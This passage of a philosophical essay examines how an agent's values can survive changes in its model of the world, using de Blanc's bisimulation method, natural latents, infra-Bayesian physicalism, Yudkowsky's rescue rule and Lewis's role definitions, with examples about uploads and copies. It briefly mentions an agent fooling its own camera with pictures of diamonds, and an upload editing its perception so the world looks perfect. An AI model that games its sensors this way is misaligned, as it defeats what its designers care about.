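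Adding nuclear hypotheses doesn't help unless *U* covers them too. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that nuclear physics is correct, but *U* assigns every nuclear world a utility of 0. One plan would turn a mountain into diamond if nuclear physics is correct, and do nothing otherwise. Another would make one extra speck of diamond, with a utility of 1, if atoms are indivisible. The first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second has one of 0.000001, so the agent chooses the second. Dai's change-collecting robot would have the same problem if it didn't crash.

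Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that carbon atoms were always atoms with six protons in the nucleus. But the old concept now covers more than one kind of atom, including carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common kind. Carbon-14 could form diamond, though half of it would decay into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. Someone has to decide whether the agent was meant to make diamond that decays.

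### De Blanc's method

Another way to avoid the problem is to define values over what an agent perceives, since its sensors can stay the same when its theories change. Peter de Blanc rejected this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy that it might manipulate. A diamond maximizer of this kind could show its camera pictures of diamonds. Similarly, an upload that wants its friends to be happy doesn't merely want to see them smile.

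De Blanc instead looked for a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. He considered only finite-state models, in which the world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation given the new state. Together, these matrices describe the whole model.

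The translation is a function φ from new states to old ones, like the *f* that Dai's robot needed. The agent scores a new state by applying φ and then *U*, written *U*∘φ. De Blanc let φ be stochastic, so it can map a new state to a mixture of old states, such as half one and half another. The new state's score is then the average of the old states' scores, weighted by their shares of the mixture.

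De Blanc wanted φ to satisfy three conditions:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on the names of their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do this.

The third condition matters most in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so if both are reasonably accurate, they should resemble each other.

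To measure resemblance, de Blanc used bisimulation, an idea from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other if each can be used to compute the other's results. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, work out what an action will do, translate the result back, and get the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The reverse should also work. This requires a second function, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc wrote as φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse.

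The round trip will rarely give exactly the right answer, so the method also needs a measure of error. De Blanc used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If an outcome *i* really has probability P(*i*) and an approximation gives it Q(*i*), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*i*) log₂ [P(*i*) / Q(*i*)].

It gives the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects Q when P is true. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, 1 if Q gives a probability of one half to something that was certain to happen, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise

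Σₓ D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The two sums check predictions about where actions lead, and the other two terms check predictions about what the agent will see. The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms. This must be a mistake, because the extra factors would make the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply, and because de Blanc describes the goal in words as making A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

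### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

The models look like this. Each column stands for the cell the agent is in. In the first two matrices, each row stands for the cell it moves to. In the third, each row stands for what it sees, which is the left end, neither end or the right end.

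```
Old model (four cells)

Move left      Move right     What it sees
1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1

New model (five cells)

Move left      Move right     What it sees
1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
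0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
```

De Blanc searched by hill-climbing, which starts from a random guess and keeps any small change that improves the score. The search sometimes got stuck on mediocre answers. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
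| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function in the other direction, φ⁻¹, was:

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end cell in the new model maps to the same end in the old one, and the new middle cell maps about equally to old cells 2 and 3. *U* was 1 for the old right end and 0 elsewhere, so *U*∘φ is 1 for the new right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the corridor, as most people would have said.

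The old right end could also correspond to cell 4 of the longer corridor, since both are three steps from the left end. De Blanc thought this reading a bit of a stretch but not absurd. The method matches the old right end to the new one mainly because the agent can see when it is at the right end.

De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells but less so of the middle. New cell 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and usually comes back as one of its neighbours. The round trip also makes predictions worse. A step left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2, but the round trip through the old model gives this a probability of only about 0.355, an error of 1.5 bits. These errors don't matter to an agent that cares only about the right end. But an agent that had wanted to stand in old cell 2 would now assign full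 value to standing in new cell 2 and half as much to standing in the middle, which is less clearly what it wanted.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models of this type, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc left open what to do if they change, or if the two models use time steps of different lengths. An enhanced upload would probably have both problems, since it could give itself new senses and run much faster.

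The first condition, that φ should ignore the names of states, creates a further difficulty. Suppose the old model includes a stranger who is permanently either at peace or in agony, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which. Swapping "peace" and "agony" throughout the old model leaves its structure unchanged, so if φ is a best translation, φ with the two swapped scores just as well. An agent that wanted the stranger to be at peace could therefore end up with a value that favours agony, even if the calculation is done correctly. Real agony usually has effects that would distinguish the two translations. But the method can preserve a value only to the extent that the value depends on differences that affect the agent's predictions.

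### One "me" and two copies

De Blanc didn't apply the method to copying, so the small example below is new. It is easy to work out by hand.

An upload wants to be in a garden. Its old model has two states, "I am in the garden" and "I am outside", with utilities of 1 and 0. It can enter or leave, and it sees flowers when inside and a wall when outside. The upload then learns that there are two copies of it, A and B. The new model has four states, because each copy can be inside or outside. Suppose A is doing the calculation, so the sensors and motors in the model are A's, and B stays where it is.

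The terms about seeing nearly determine φ. In the old model, being in the garden and seeing flowers always go together, so A₀φ equals φ. To predict perfectly what A sees, φ must map a new state to "I am in the garden" when A is there and to "I am outside" when A isn't, wherever B is.

Some error remains, because the old model contains no information about B. If A enters the garden, the old model predicts "I am in the garden", and φ⁻¹ has to turn this into a state of the new model. The best it can do is give equal probability to B being in and B being out, which adds one bit of error. There are four states and two actions, so the total error is eight bits. This error doesn't depend on φ, because in the old model "enter" leads to the garden and "leave" leads outside wherever the upload starts. Every other term is zero when φ follows A, so no φ can do better.

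B can do the same calculation with its own sensors and motors, and will get a φ that follows B. The two translated values are:

| Who is in the garden | Score computed by A | Score computed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the garden has room for only one, the copies now want incompatible things. They started with the same *U*, believe the same new model and used the same method, and neither made a mistake.

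They might prefer a compromise in which each copy counts as half of "me", so that the garden with only one of them in it scores 0.5 for both. They could then at least agree on a goal. But this φ predicts only a 50% chance that A sees flowers when A alone is in the garden, and makes a similar mistake when B alone is there. Its error is at least two bits larger, so the method rules it out. A φ that followed B would have infinite error by A's standards, because it would sometimes assign probability 1 to A seeing a wall when A was seeing flowers.

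De Blanc's method in effect assumes an answer to the question of personal identity. It identifies the part of the new world that best predicts a particular set of sensors, so someone must first specify which sensors are the agent's own. Parfit thought that an upload about to divide should care about both successors. De Blanc's method can't express this, and it can't really be used before the copying, when neither successor's sensors are more clearly the agent's own.

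It treats splitting in general similarly. Carbon-14 would count as carbon if it behaved enough like carbon in the agent's experiments. This is a reasonable start, but how well a state helps with prediction is different from how much it matters.

### Natural latents

De Blanc's method always produces some translation, however poor. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about when a concept is sure to have a good counterpart in a new model, even before anyone knows what that model will be.

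A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose an old model and a new one make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell asked when the old latent, Λ, is guaranteed to be a function of the new one, so that anyone who knows the new latent's value can work out the old one's.

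Their answer uses two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once Λ is known, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second condition, redundancy, is that Λ can be computed from either observation alone, so Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

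*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the theory, gives a simple example. Alice draws some random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are all that the two pictures share, and anyone can read them off either picture. A more useful example is temperature, which you can estimate well from any small region of a gas at equilibrium. Once you know the temperature, the exact positions of molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant region.

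The theorem assumes that the old and new latents both satisfy mediation. Under this assumption, the old latent is a function of every possible new latent if and only if the old latent also satisfies redundancy.

The proof is intuitive. If Λ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it. The new latent explains everything the two observations have in common, so it must contain that information too. To see why redundancy is necessary, consider a new model that uses X₁ itself as its latent. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. If the old latent is to be a function of *every* possible new latent, it must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument of X₂. Mediation is needed to exclude trivial concepts. A concept that had the same value in every possible situation would survive any change of model, but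 no one could use it to prefer one situation to another.

Real systems don't satisfy these conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates some error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If ε₁ is the failure of mediation and ε₂ is the uncertainty about the old latent that remains after seeing either observation, then someone who knows the new latent will be uncertain about the old one by at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side as the first, so seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority side. The coin's bias must therefore determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

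For an upload, this is much better than a best guess. If "person" were a natural latent of its old model, an enhanced mind with unfamiliar concepts would still have to represent persons in some form, as long as it explained the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell think there is plenty of evidence that minds tend to share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what the words might refer to, and different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. But babies have human brains, and the networks mostly learn from text and photographs that humans made, so it is harder to say whether a much more intelligent mind would still share these concepts.

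### Whether "person" and "desire" would qualify

To test "person", we could take X₁ to be what a woman called Anna does this week and X₂ to be what she does in a week next year. Her character looks like a reasonable candidate for the latent, because character more or less lasts while moods and meals change. Wentworth and Lorell describe a more abstract system in which some features last and others get scrambled, and argue that the lasting part should be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

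But character doesn't explain everything the two weeks have in common. Anna may be learning the cello in both, or still be angry with her brother. To satisfy mediation, the latent has to include more of her memories and plans. One week's behaviour can't reveal all of these, so redundancy holds less well when they are added. The concept most likely to carry over is probably somewhat narrower than the Anna her friends love, perhaps roughly her temperament and lasting commitments.

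If an upload is copied, and X₁ is what copy A does and X₂ is what copy B does, the character and memories from before the copying may be close to a natural latent between X₁ and X₂. This supports the idea of a person as a pattern that both copies share, but not the idea of "the one who is me", which concerns a difference between the copies. It also doesn't determine whether to count the pattern once or twice.

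"Desire" is harder to translate. A father's love for his daughter affects how he spends his money, what he talks about and which phone calls he answers, and a stranger could infer it from any of these. More ordinary desires are often harder to infer from behavior. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Alice had two reasons for going to her office, and her trip alone doesn't reveal which one moved her. If wanting and liking can occur separately, as they did in Berridge's rats, what someone seeks out may tell us little about what they enjoy.

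The error bound makes this problem worse. Suppose we could judge whether somebody wants to leave a party with 89% confidence from what they say alone, and with the same confidence from what they do alone. Each then leaves about half a bit of doubt, and the theorem guarantees only that the new model will leave at most one bit. A yes-or-no question never involves more than one bit of doubt, so this guarantees nothing. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to show that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, a strict one does too, which would have made the strict conditions less of a worry. They withdrew the proof when they found a fatal flaw, as they explain in their online post of *Natural Latents*.

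A concept that fails the test may still have a counterpart in the new model. The theorem only implies that nobody can guarantee this without checking.

The bigger obstacle for an upload is the assumption that the two models make the same predictions. An upload would adopt a new model of minds because it predicted better than the old one. According to the discussion beneath the post, the theorems can fail even when the predictions differ only slightly, although a version built on an idealised theory of induction does better. The guarantee is therefore most reliable where folk psychology already predicts as well as any model could, but those cases wouldn't trouble an upload.

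A commenter there also points out that humans often care about things that ordinary sensors can't settle, such as a pain that someone hides well. An upload could get round this by counting the contents of its own memory as observations. A severe pain should leave traces in many parts of its mind, so the redundancy condition might hold rather well. But folk psychology makes no predictions about those variables, so the two models wouldn't meet the condition that they agree about observations.

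Even a perfect natural latent can fail to determine how an old concept applies in a new situation. By the theorem, the old concept is a function of the new one with probability 1 under the models' shared predictions. But if the old model assigned zero probability to two people merging into one, the function can take any value for merged minds, or be undefined, even if it works well for everyone else.

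### Values over events and computations

Other researchers have tried to define values in terms of things that don't have to change when the agent's theory of physics does. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), objected to the assumption that a rational agent's utility function must take a complete physical description of the world as its input. Under that assumption, if the world is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must include a way to detect beauty from a description of quarks.

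Demski preferred a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent gives probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "my friend is happy tomorrow". Tables and quarks are then on an equal footing, because the agent infers both from experience. The utilities only have to fit together. If two events X and Y can't both happen, the utility of one or the other happening is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

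U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

For example, if "happy at home" has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 8, and "happy at work" has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 4, then "happy at home or at work" has a utility of 7.

This is an attractive account of how people already keep their values while accepting physics. The upload can keep valuing its friend's happiness and learn from experience which patterns of neurons go with it, without having to define happiness in terms of neurons. A reviewer of the essay replied that this is only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't say what language the events belong to or how the agent should revise the events' utilities as it learns.

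For example, suppose an upload has been copied, and "exactly one copy is in the garden" has a utility of 1, with copies A and B equally likely to be the one there. The averaging rule requires only that the utilities of the two possibilities average 1, so they could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. The upload's values can be coherent and still leave open which copy it cares about.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a more radical approach, trying to avoid ontological crises by placing value in computations instead of physical things. The question of which programs the universe is running still makes sense when the theory of physics changes. A friend's happiness would count the same whether neurons or a computer produced it.

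Making this precise requires a definition of when the universe is running a program. Roughly, it is running one if the physical facts fit only one answer to the computation. When someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, for example, the display would have been different if the answer weren't 63. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes an agent's beliefs about physics and about what programs output, and works out which programs the universe may be running. The beliefs are infra-Bayesian, meaning the agent considers a whole set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the approach is for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world is always in this position, since it can't contain a complete description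 of something larger than itself.

The original theory had a strange consequence, roughly that running more computations can never make things worse (the monotonicity principle). For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome and an extra copy is never bad. In Kosoy and Appel's version, only the best-off copy counts. A and B would stop quarrelling about the garden, because both would be satisfied if either of them was in it. But an upload with one copy in the garden and ninety in misery would consider itself as well off as if all ninety-one were in the garden. Kosoy and Appel found this odd too. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that people should perhaps just accept the consequence.

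*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a new version of the bridge transform that removes the principle. A selfish agent with several copies can now care about them in many ways, which is a clear improvement, but the mathematics no longer determines which way it should use. The upload could add up how well its copies are doing, take the average, or look only at the worst-off. It would also still have to specify which computations are its friend's happiness and which are pain, which requires the concepts that its new picture of the mind has put in doubt.

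## The default rule that a value passes to whatever its object is made of

With all of these formal methods, somebody still has to decide which part of the new picture the old value was about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed a starting point in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the reference site Arbital. His default rule is that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

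The name "rescue" plays on "saving the phenomena", the old principle that a new scientific theory must still predict what people already see. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise. Yudkowsky wanted theories about what things are made of to change our values as little as the Sun-centred theory changed what people see at sunrise.

### The heat example

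Yudkowsky imagines that our species values warmth for its own sake. People want the world outside to be warm, not only to feel warm inside a coat, in the same way that they want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. Then physicists suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People try to picture this, but they feel no warmth however fast they imagine the particles moving, so they reject the theory. The physicists later prove it.

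People who value heat can react in two ways when they learn that it consists of moving particles. One is to despair, concluding that only particles exist, that they have no temperature, and that the heat felt in hot water is an illusion. The other, a rescue, is to accept that valuable things can have parts and that heat is still in the water, made of particles. Since picturing particles doesn't stir people's feelings by itself, they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of particles moving fast.

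According to Yudkowsky, people's feelings attach automatically to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is simple, and not to the picture they learn from physics. If someone feels nothing when they imagine particles, this therefore reflects how human imagination works and is no evidence that warmth was never worth having.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who say "There is really no such thing as heat!" are combining two claims. One is that heat isn't a basic ingredient of physics, which is true. The other is that only a basic ingredient could deserve warm feelings, which no experiment could show. His own rule is also normative. He claims only that people should carry their values over in this way unless they have some reason not to, and doesn't predict that they will.

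Yudkowsky's main argument against the opposite policy, valuing only what is basic, is that our built-in picture of the world was never likely to match the lowest level of physics, so anyone who follows that policy is bound to be disappointed. This is a good argument against insisting on basic ingredients, but it doesn't show that Y deserves the value, because people are sometimes right to be disappointed. Arbital introduces a related theory, about what people would want if they knew all the facts, by asking whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the fridge. One might similarly ask whether moving particles are only a substitute for the warmth someone wants. Yudkowsky's answer is that they aren't, because the moving particles are the heat that person wanted. But the rule then works only where we can tell that Y really is X, and not just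 something similar.

We can see that heat is molecular motion, because picturing fast molecules shaking an ice cube apart and jostling their slower neighbours explains why heat melts ice and flows from hot things to cold ones. It is even easier to see that socks are woven thread, and nobody feels a loss on learning this. It is much harder to picture how brain processes could be happiness, so imagining joy whenever certain neurons fire may feel like lying to oneself. Yudkowsky argued that the rule holds just as well when the link is hard to see. That seems a little hasty, because seeing the link is how we check that nothing is missing, and someone who doubts that suffering exists as people conceive it can't yet make that check.

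### Why consistency can't decide

Yudkowsky describes three agents who have learned that warmth is the motion of particles. The confused agent likes warmth and believes the physics, but doesn't yet know how the two fit together and wants to work it out. The indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The reconciled agent feels about moving particles the way people used to feel about warmth, and wants to keep feeling that way.

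The confused agent could become either the reconciled agent, whose utility function rises with the motion of particles, or the indifferent agent, whose function gives that motion no weight. Both are consistent, and neither would choose to become the other. The indifferent agent would find an argument for warmth about as persuasive as we would find an argument for making paperclips, and the reconciled agent would be just as unmoved by arguments for giving warmth up. So the confused agent can't decide which to become just by trying to be consistent.

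Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the feelings that the confused agent still has. The agent presumably doesn't want to become something that cares about nothing, and it would rather go on liking warm summers. This appeal might persuade someone who, like most people, has feelings but no settled principles, though it isn't meant as a proof.

Yudkowsky admits that the word "should" in his rule may also need rescuing, since many people think of rightness as a basic property that any intelligent mind would have to obey. This makes the reasoning circular, but he thinks it is consistent, because people who have rescued "should" will still think they should have rescued it. The indifferent agent can approve of its own past in the same way, so the circular reasoning adds little support for the rule. The confused agent's feelings are what count, and only while it has them. A human who despairs still has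 those feelings and may recover, but an upload could delete them.

Yudkowsky also suggests asking what someone would value if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to panic about it. Children who learned early that heat is motion would probably like a warm room as much as anyone. This test helps discount the shock of a discovery. But people who grow up with an injustice often take it for granted too, so the test may show only that a translation is comfortable to live with.

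### One value, several underlying things

People call both chili peppers and fireplaces hot. Suppose the warmth-lovers had valued both, and then learned that a chili only sets off the nerves that detect heat. Under the default rule, they would keep valuing both, but as two separate good things instead of one. Or they might decide that they had never cared about chilies. Yudkowsky allows for either, but gives no method for choosing.

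Even without the chilies, heat is more complicated than the example suggests. Temperature depends on the average energy of the particles' random motion, so a lukewarm bath is cooler than a cup of boiling tea although it contains far more thermal energy in total. People who wanted a warmer world and learned that heat is moving particles would still have to decide whether a small scalding lake was better than a large mild one.

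Stuart Armstrong describes a more awkward case in *Go west, young man! Preferences in (imperfect) maps*. A dying parent gives their child an old map and a compass and tells the child to go west. Neither knows that the world is round. The instruction is clear enough until the child reaches the edge of the map. One reader suggested three things it might mean. If the aim is to travel as far westward as possible, the child should board a space station with a westward orbit. If the aim is to end up as far west as possible, the child must choose a line where west ends and stop just before it. Or the parent may have known of a pot of gold a few miles away. The words "go west" don't settle which meaning is right, so the child would have to work out why the parent said them.

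Armstrong thinks most human values are like this. They are defined within our mental models of the world, and a better model can break up the concepts they rely on. The warmth-lovers' new model happened to have an obvious place for their old value.

### Going back to the feeling beneath a theory

Some values rest on a false theory, and applying the rule directly to them gives silly results. Suppose the warmth-lovers had believed in caloric fluid and had concluded that caloric made warm rooms good. Once they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could value whatever in physics most resembled it, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky proposes that they instead go back to what they valued before they heard of caloric. They already liked warmth then, so they can drop the theory and attach the original feeling to moving particles.

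Someone who thought that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stopped believing in God, has a similar choice. They could mourn God's absence forever, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the feelings that drew them to the theory and ask what those feelings apply to in a world without God. Each option is stable once someone has settled into it, but Yudkowsky expects a confused person to prefer the last.

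Rewinding isn't always possible. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. If they start to doubt that she knows everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might decide to obey queens who know a great deal, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible, though he admits they would probably just ask the Queen. An upload may have the same problem with its sense of self. It can rewind past a belief in souls, but if Tsongkhapa was right that the sense of being someone who lasts is innate, it has no earlier sense of self to rewind to.

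Other moral theories don't depend on any factual mistake. Yudkowsky's example is a libertarian who believes that property should change hands only by consent, then notices that her body constantly swaps atoms with the public air. She could give up on ownership, or start again from the feeling that effort deserves a reward. But she could also say that people can own atoms, that hers are a changing collection, and that breathing isn't theft. She can keep the whole theory because no false belief led her to it.

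It is hard to say which explicit theories an agent should keep. Yudkowsky was thinking of a superintelligence that works out what someone would want if they knew more, but an enhanced upload would face the same question about itself. It could keep every theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch, distrust those it reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings.

One argument for keeping theories is that people should judge mostly the same things to be right after a rescue as before it. Another is that they wouldn't feel helped if a helper discarded convictions that contained no factual error. Yudkowsky sets out, without endorsing, the opposing argument that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. If so, most current theories are incoherent, evil or both, and people may have chosen some of them mainly because they strongly support a favoured group.

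But some of our best values are explicit theories too. No one is born believing that all sapient beings should have rights. People worked this out over a long history that may have included factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal. Christian theology does seem to have helped turn people against slavery. Strict rewinding would discard this conviction along with the theology, just as it discarded the value placed on caloric. It seems better to ask whether people would still hold a conviction after learning how they came by it. Most opponents of slavery would, but it is hard to imagine anyone still valuing caloric.

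Yudkowsky also considers working out where each policy leads and showing one person the results, in the hope that one of the outcomes would be plainly horrifying. But he points out that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which a glorious death in battle mattered so little.

Armstrong points out that going back to something more basic can lose part of a value. Many children learn that sick people deserve sympathy. As adults they may argue about whether obesity is a disease, and one sensible suggestion is to drop the word "disease" and ask whether blaming people does any good. This replaces a duty to the sick with a general objection to pointless harm. For some people that objection was always the reason for the duty, but others learned the duty as a duty, and they lose part of what they valued. One reader replied that this only breaks the value into simpler parts. Armstrong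 accepts that people may sometimes want to simplify their values, but wants them to notice what they lose.

### Values that already reach the world through perception

One objection to Dai was that perception already connects people's values to the world. If so, nobody needs to invent a translation. Let *p* be the process by which a state of the world, *w*, produces a person's mental picture of it, and let *j* be the judgement that the person makes of that picture. The two together give every state a value:

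V(*w*) = *j*(*p*(*w*)).

A thing then counts as warm if it makes *p* produce a picture of something warm, so nobody has to decide what warmth is made of.

One drawback is that *p* makes mistakes. If a miserable friend smiles convincingly, *p* represents the friend as happy, and V counts the evening as a success. The warmth-lovers would have rejected this, since they wanted warmth and not an impression of it. A defender can reply that people who discover the misery will object, and that their readiness to object is part of their values. This is fair, but it means that their values are V plus whatever corrections they would make to it, and they may not know which corrections to make.

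Dai asked what *p* could be, since it has to take any state of the world as input. The answer was that we find out what *p* is as we learn how brains depend on their surroundings, and that *p* can be well defined even if nobody can write it down. This works as long as the person's brain can produce the picture. People also care about what happens after they die, and buy life insurance, but a dead brain produces no picture for *j* to evaluate.

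Enhancement causes a further problem because it changes *p*. If an upgraded upload's new *p* produces pictures that contain no persons, its old judgement, *j*, has nothing to work on, and the upload is in the same position as the robot. Even if *j* could still judge the new pictures, an upload that always used its latest *p* could make *j* rate the world as perfect by editing *p* until everything looked like a happy friend. The upload therefore has to settle on one version of *p*, and the obvious candidate is the one from before the first upgrade. It could store a snapshot of its old self and consult it in difficult cases.

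But the snapshot can judge only what the upload shows it. Suppose two friends have merged, and the upload wants to know whether it has lost anyone. The snapshot may grieve if it sees a single face speaking in a new voice, but it will probably be relieved if it sees two familiar faces chatting. Neither display has to contain anything false, so the upload chooses the translation when it chooses the display. It could explain everything and let the snapshot ask questions, but then the snapshot would be learning the new ontology and might have the same crisis.

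### Names that go to whatever fills the role

The rescue rule needs some way to tell whether Y is X, and philosophers of science have one. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces it with a story in which a detective tells the people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z got a lead pipe from X in the billiard room, X fired three shots through the French windows, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but the story gives each of them a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, then X is Plum. This follows from what the detective meant by "X", so nobody has to decide it.

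Lewis treated words for mental states in the same way. He started from the platitudes that everyone knows about what causes pain, what pain makes people do, and how it affects their other mental states. Together they describe a role, and pain is whatever fills it. If physiologists find that a certain neural state fills the role, pain is that neural state. A few of the platitudes can be wrong, because a word can refer to something that fits them imperfectly, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well.

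The formal version, in Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), builds on a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who worked with Stich). Write the theory as one long sentence, T(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), in which the *t*s are its new terms. Then replace each new term with a variable, and say only that some things fit the description:

∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Lewis added that if exactly one set of things fits, the terms name those things. If nothing comes close, as with phlogiston, the terms name nothing. He thought they should also name nothing if several sets fit equally well, because the only alternative was to pick one arbitrarily. Although the method shows how to do without the new terms, Lewis preferred to call it a vindication of them, since it also shows there is no good reason to want to do without them.

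Lewis's method fits rescue well, since it identifies what X is and Yudkowsky's rule is to go on caring about it. But Lewis defines mental terms together, so if common-sense psychology turned out to be badly wrong, "pain" and "belief" would both fail to refer. Yudkowsky's rule lets an upload try to rescue one value at a time. Something can also fill a role without inheriting the value attached to it. When a widower remarries, his new wife fills the same role as his first wife, but he may still miss his first wife.

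Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, held that mental states are identical to neural states only contingently, so other states could have filled the same roles. In an upload, a state of the computer fills the role of pain, and by this test the upload's pain is real. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, objects that this style of reduction neglects what grounds mental states. An upload might complain that it knows which state fills the role of pain in a brain and which fills it in a computer, but not what makes either of them pain.

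Nobody can say exactly which platitudes belong to the definition of a word. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that this doesn't normally matter, because an imprecise definition can still leave no doubt about what the word refers to. His argument is more reassuring for ordinary human pain than for minds that can rearrange their own parts, where a small change in the list of platitudes might well change what "pain" refers to.

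Ties would also matter more. Suppose there are ten platitudes about happiness. In an upload's friend, one process fits eight of them and another fits five, so her happiness is the first process. After she upgrades her mind, each process fits seven. If no other process fits more, Lewis's method implies that "her happiness" no longer refers to anything, even if she enjoys her days much as before. That may be acceptable for the detective's X, but it is hard to accept for the happiness of someone you love.

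*Radical Interpretation PS*, a postscript by Lewis, suggests two less drastic options for when several interpretations of a man's attitudes fit equally well. We can credit the man, Karl, only with the attitudes that all the interpretations give him, or with every attitude that any of them gives him. An upload could similarly count its friend as happy only when both processes are running, or whenever at least one is.

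### "My survival" and "her happiness"

Suppose an upload has always believed that it had a soul, then learns that it is a program and its operator has moved it between servers hundreds of times. It has never had a copy. Rescue gives a clear answer in this case. The upload wanted to see tomorrow before it had any theory about souls, so it can go back to that wish. It turns out to reach tomorrow through a process that preserves its memories, plans and character, and it should care about that process as much as it cared about surviving.

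The rule also gives the upload a reason to reject what Parfit called the Extreme Claim, that without a deep fact of identity nobody has reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Someone who accepts this claim is rather like the people who gave up on warmth because heat wasn't basic. Under the rule, concern for one's own future is the default, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why only a deep fact could have justified it.

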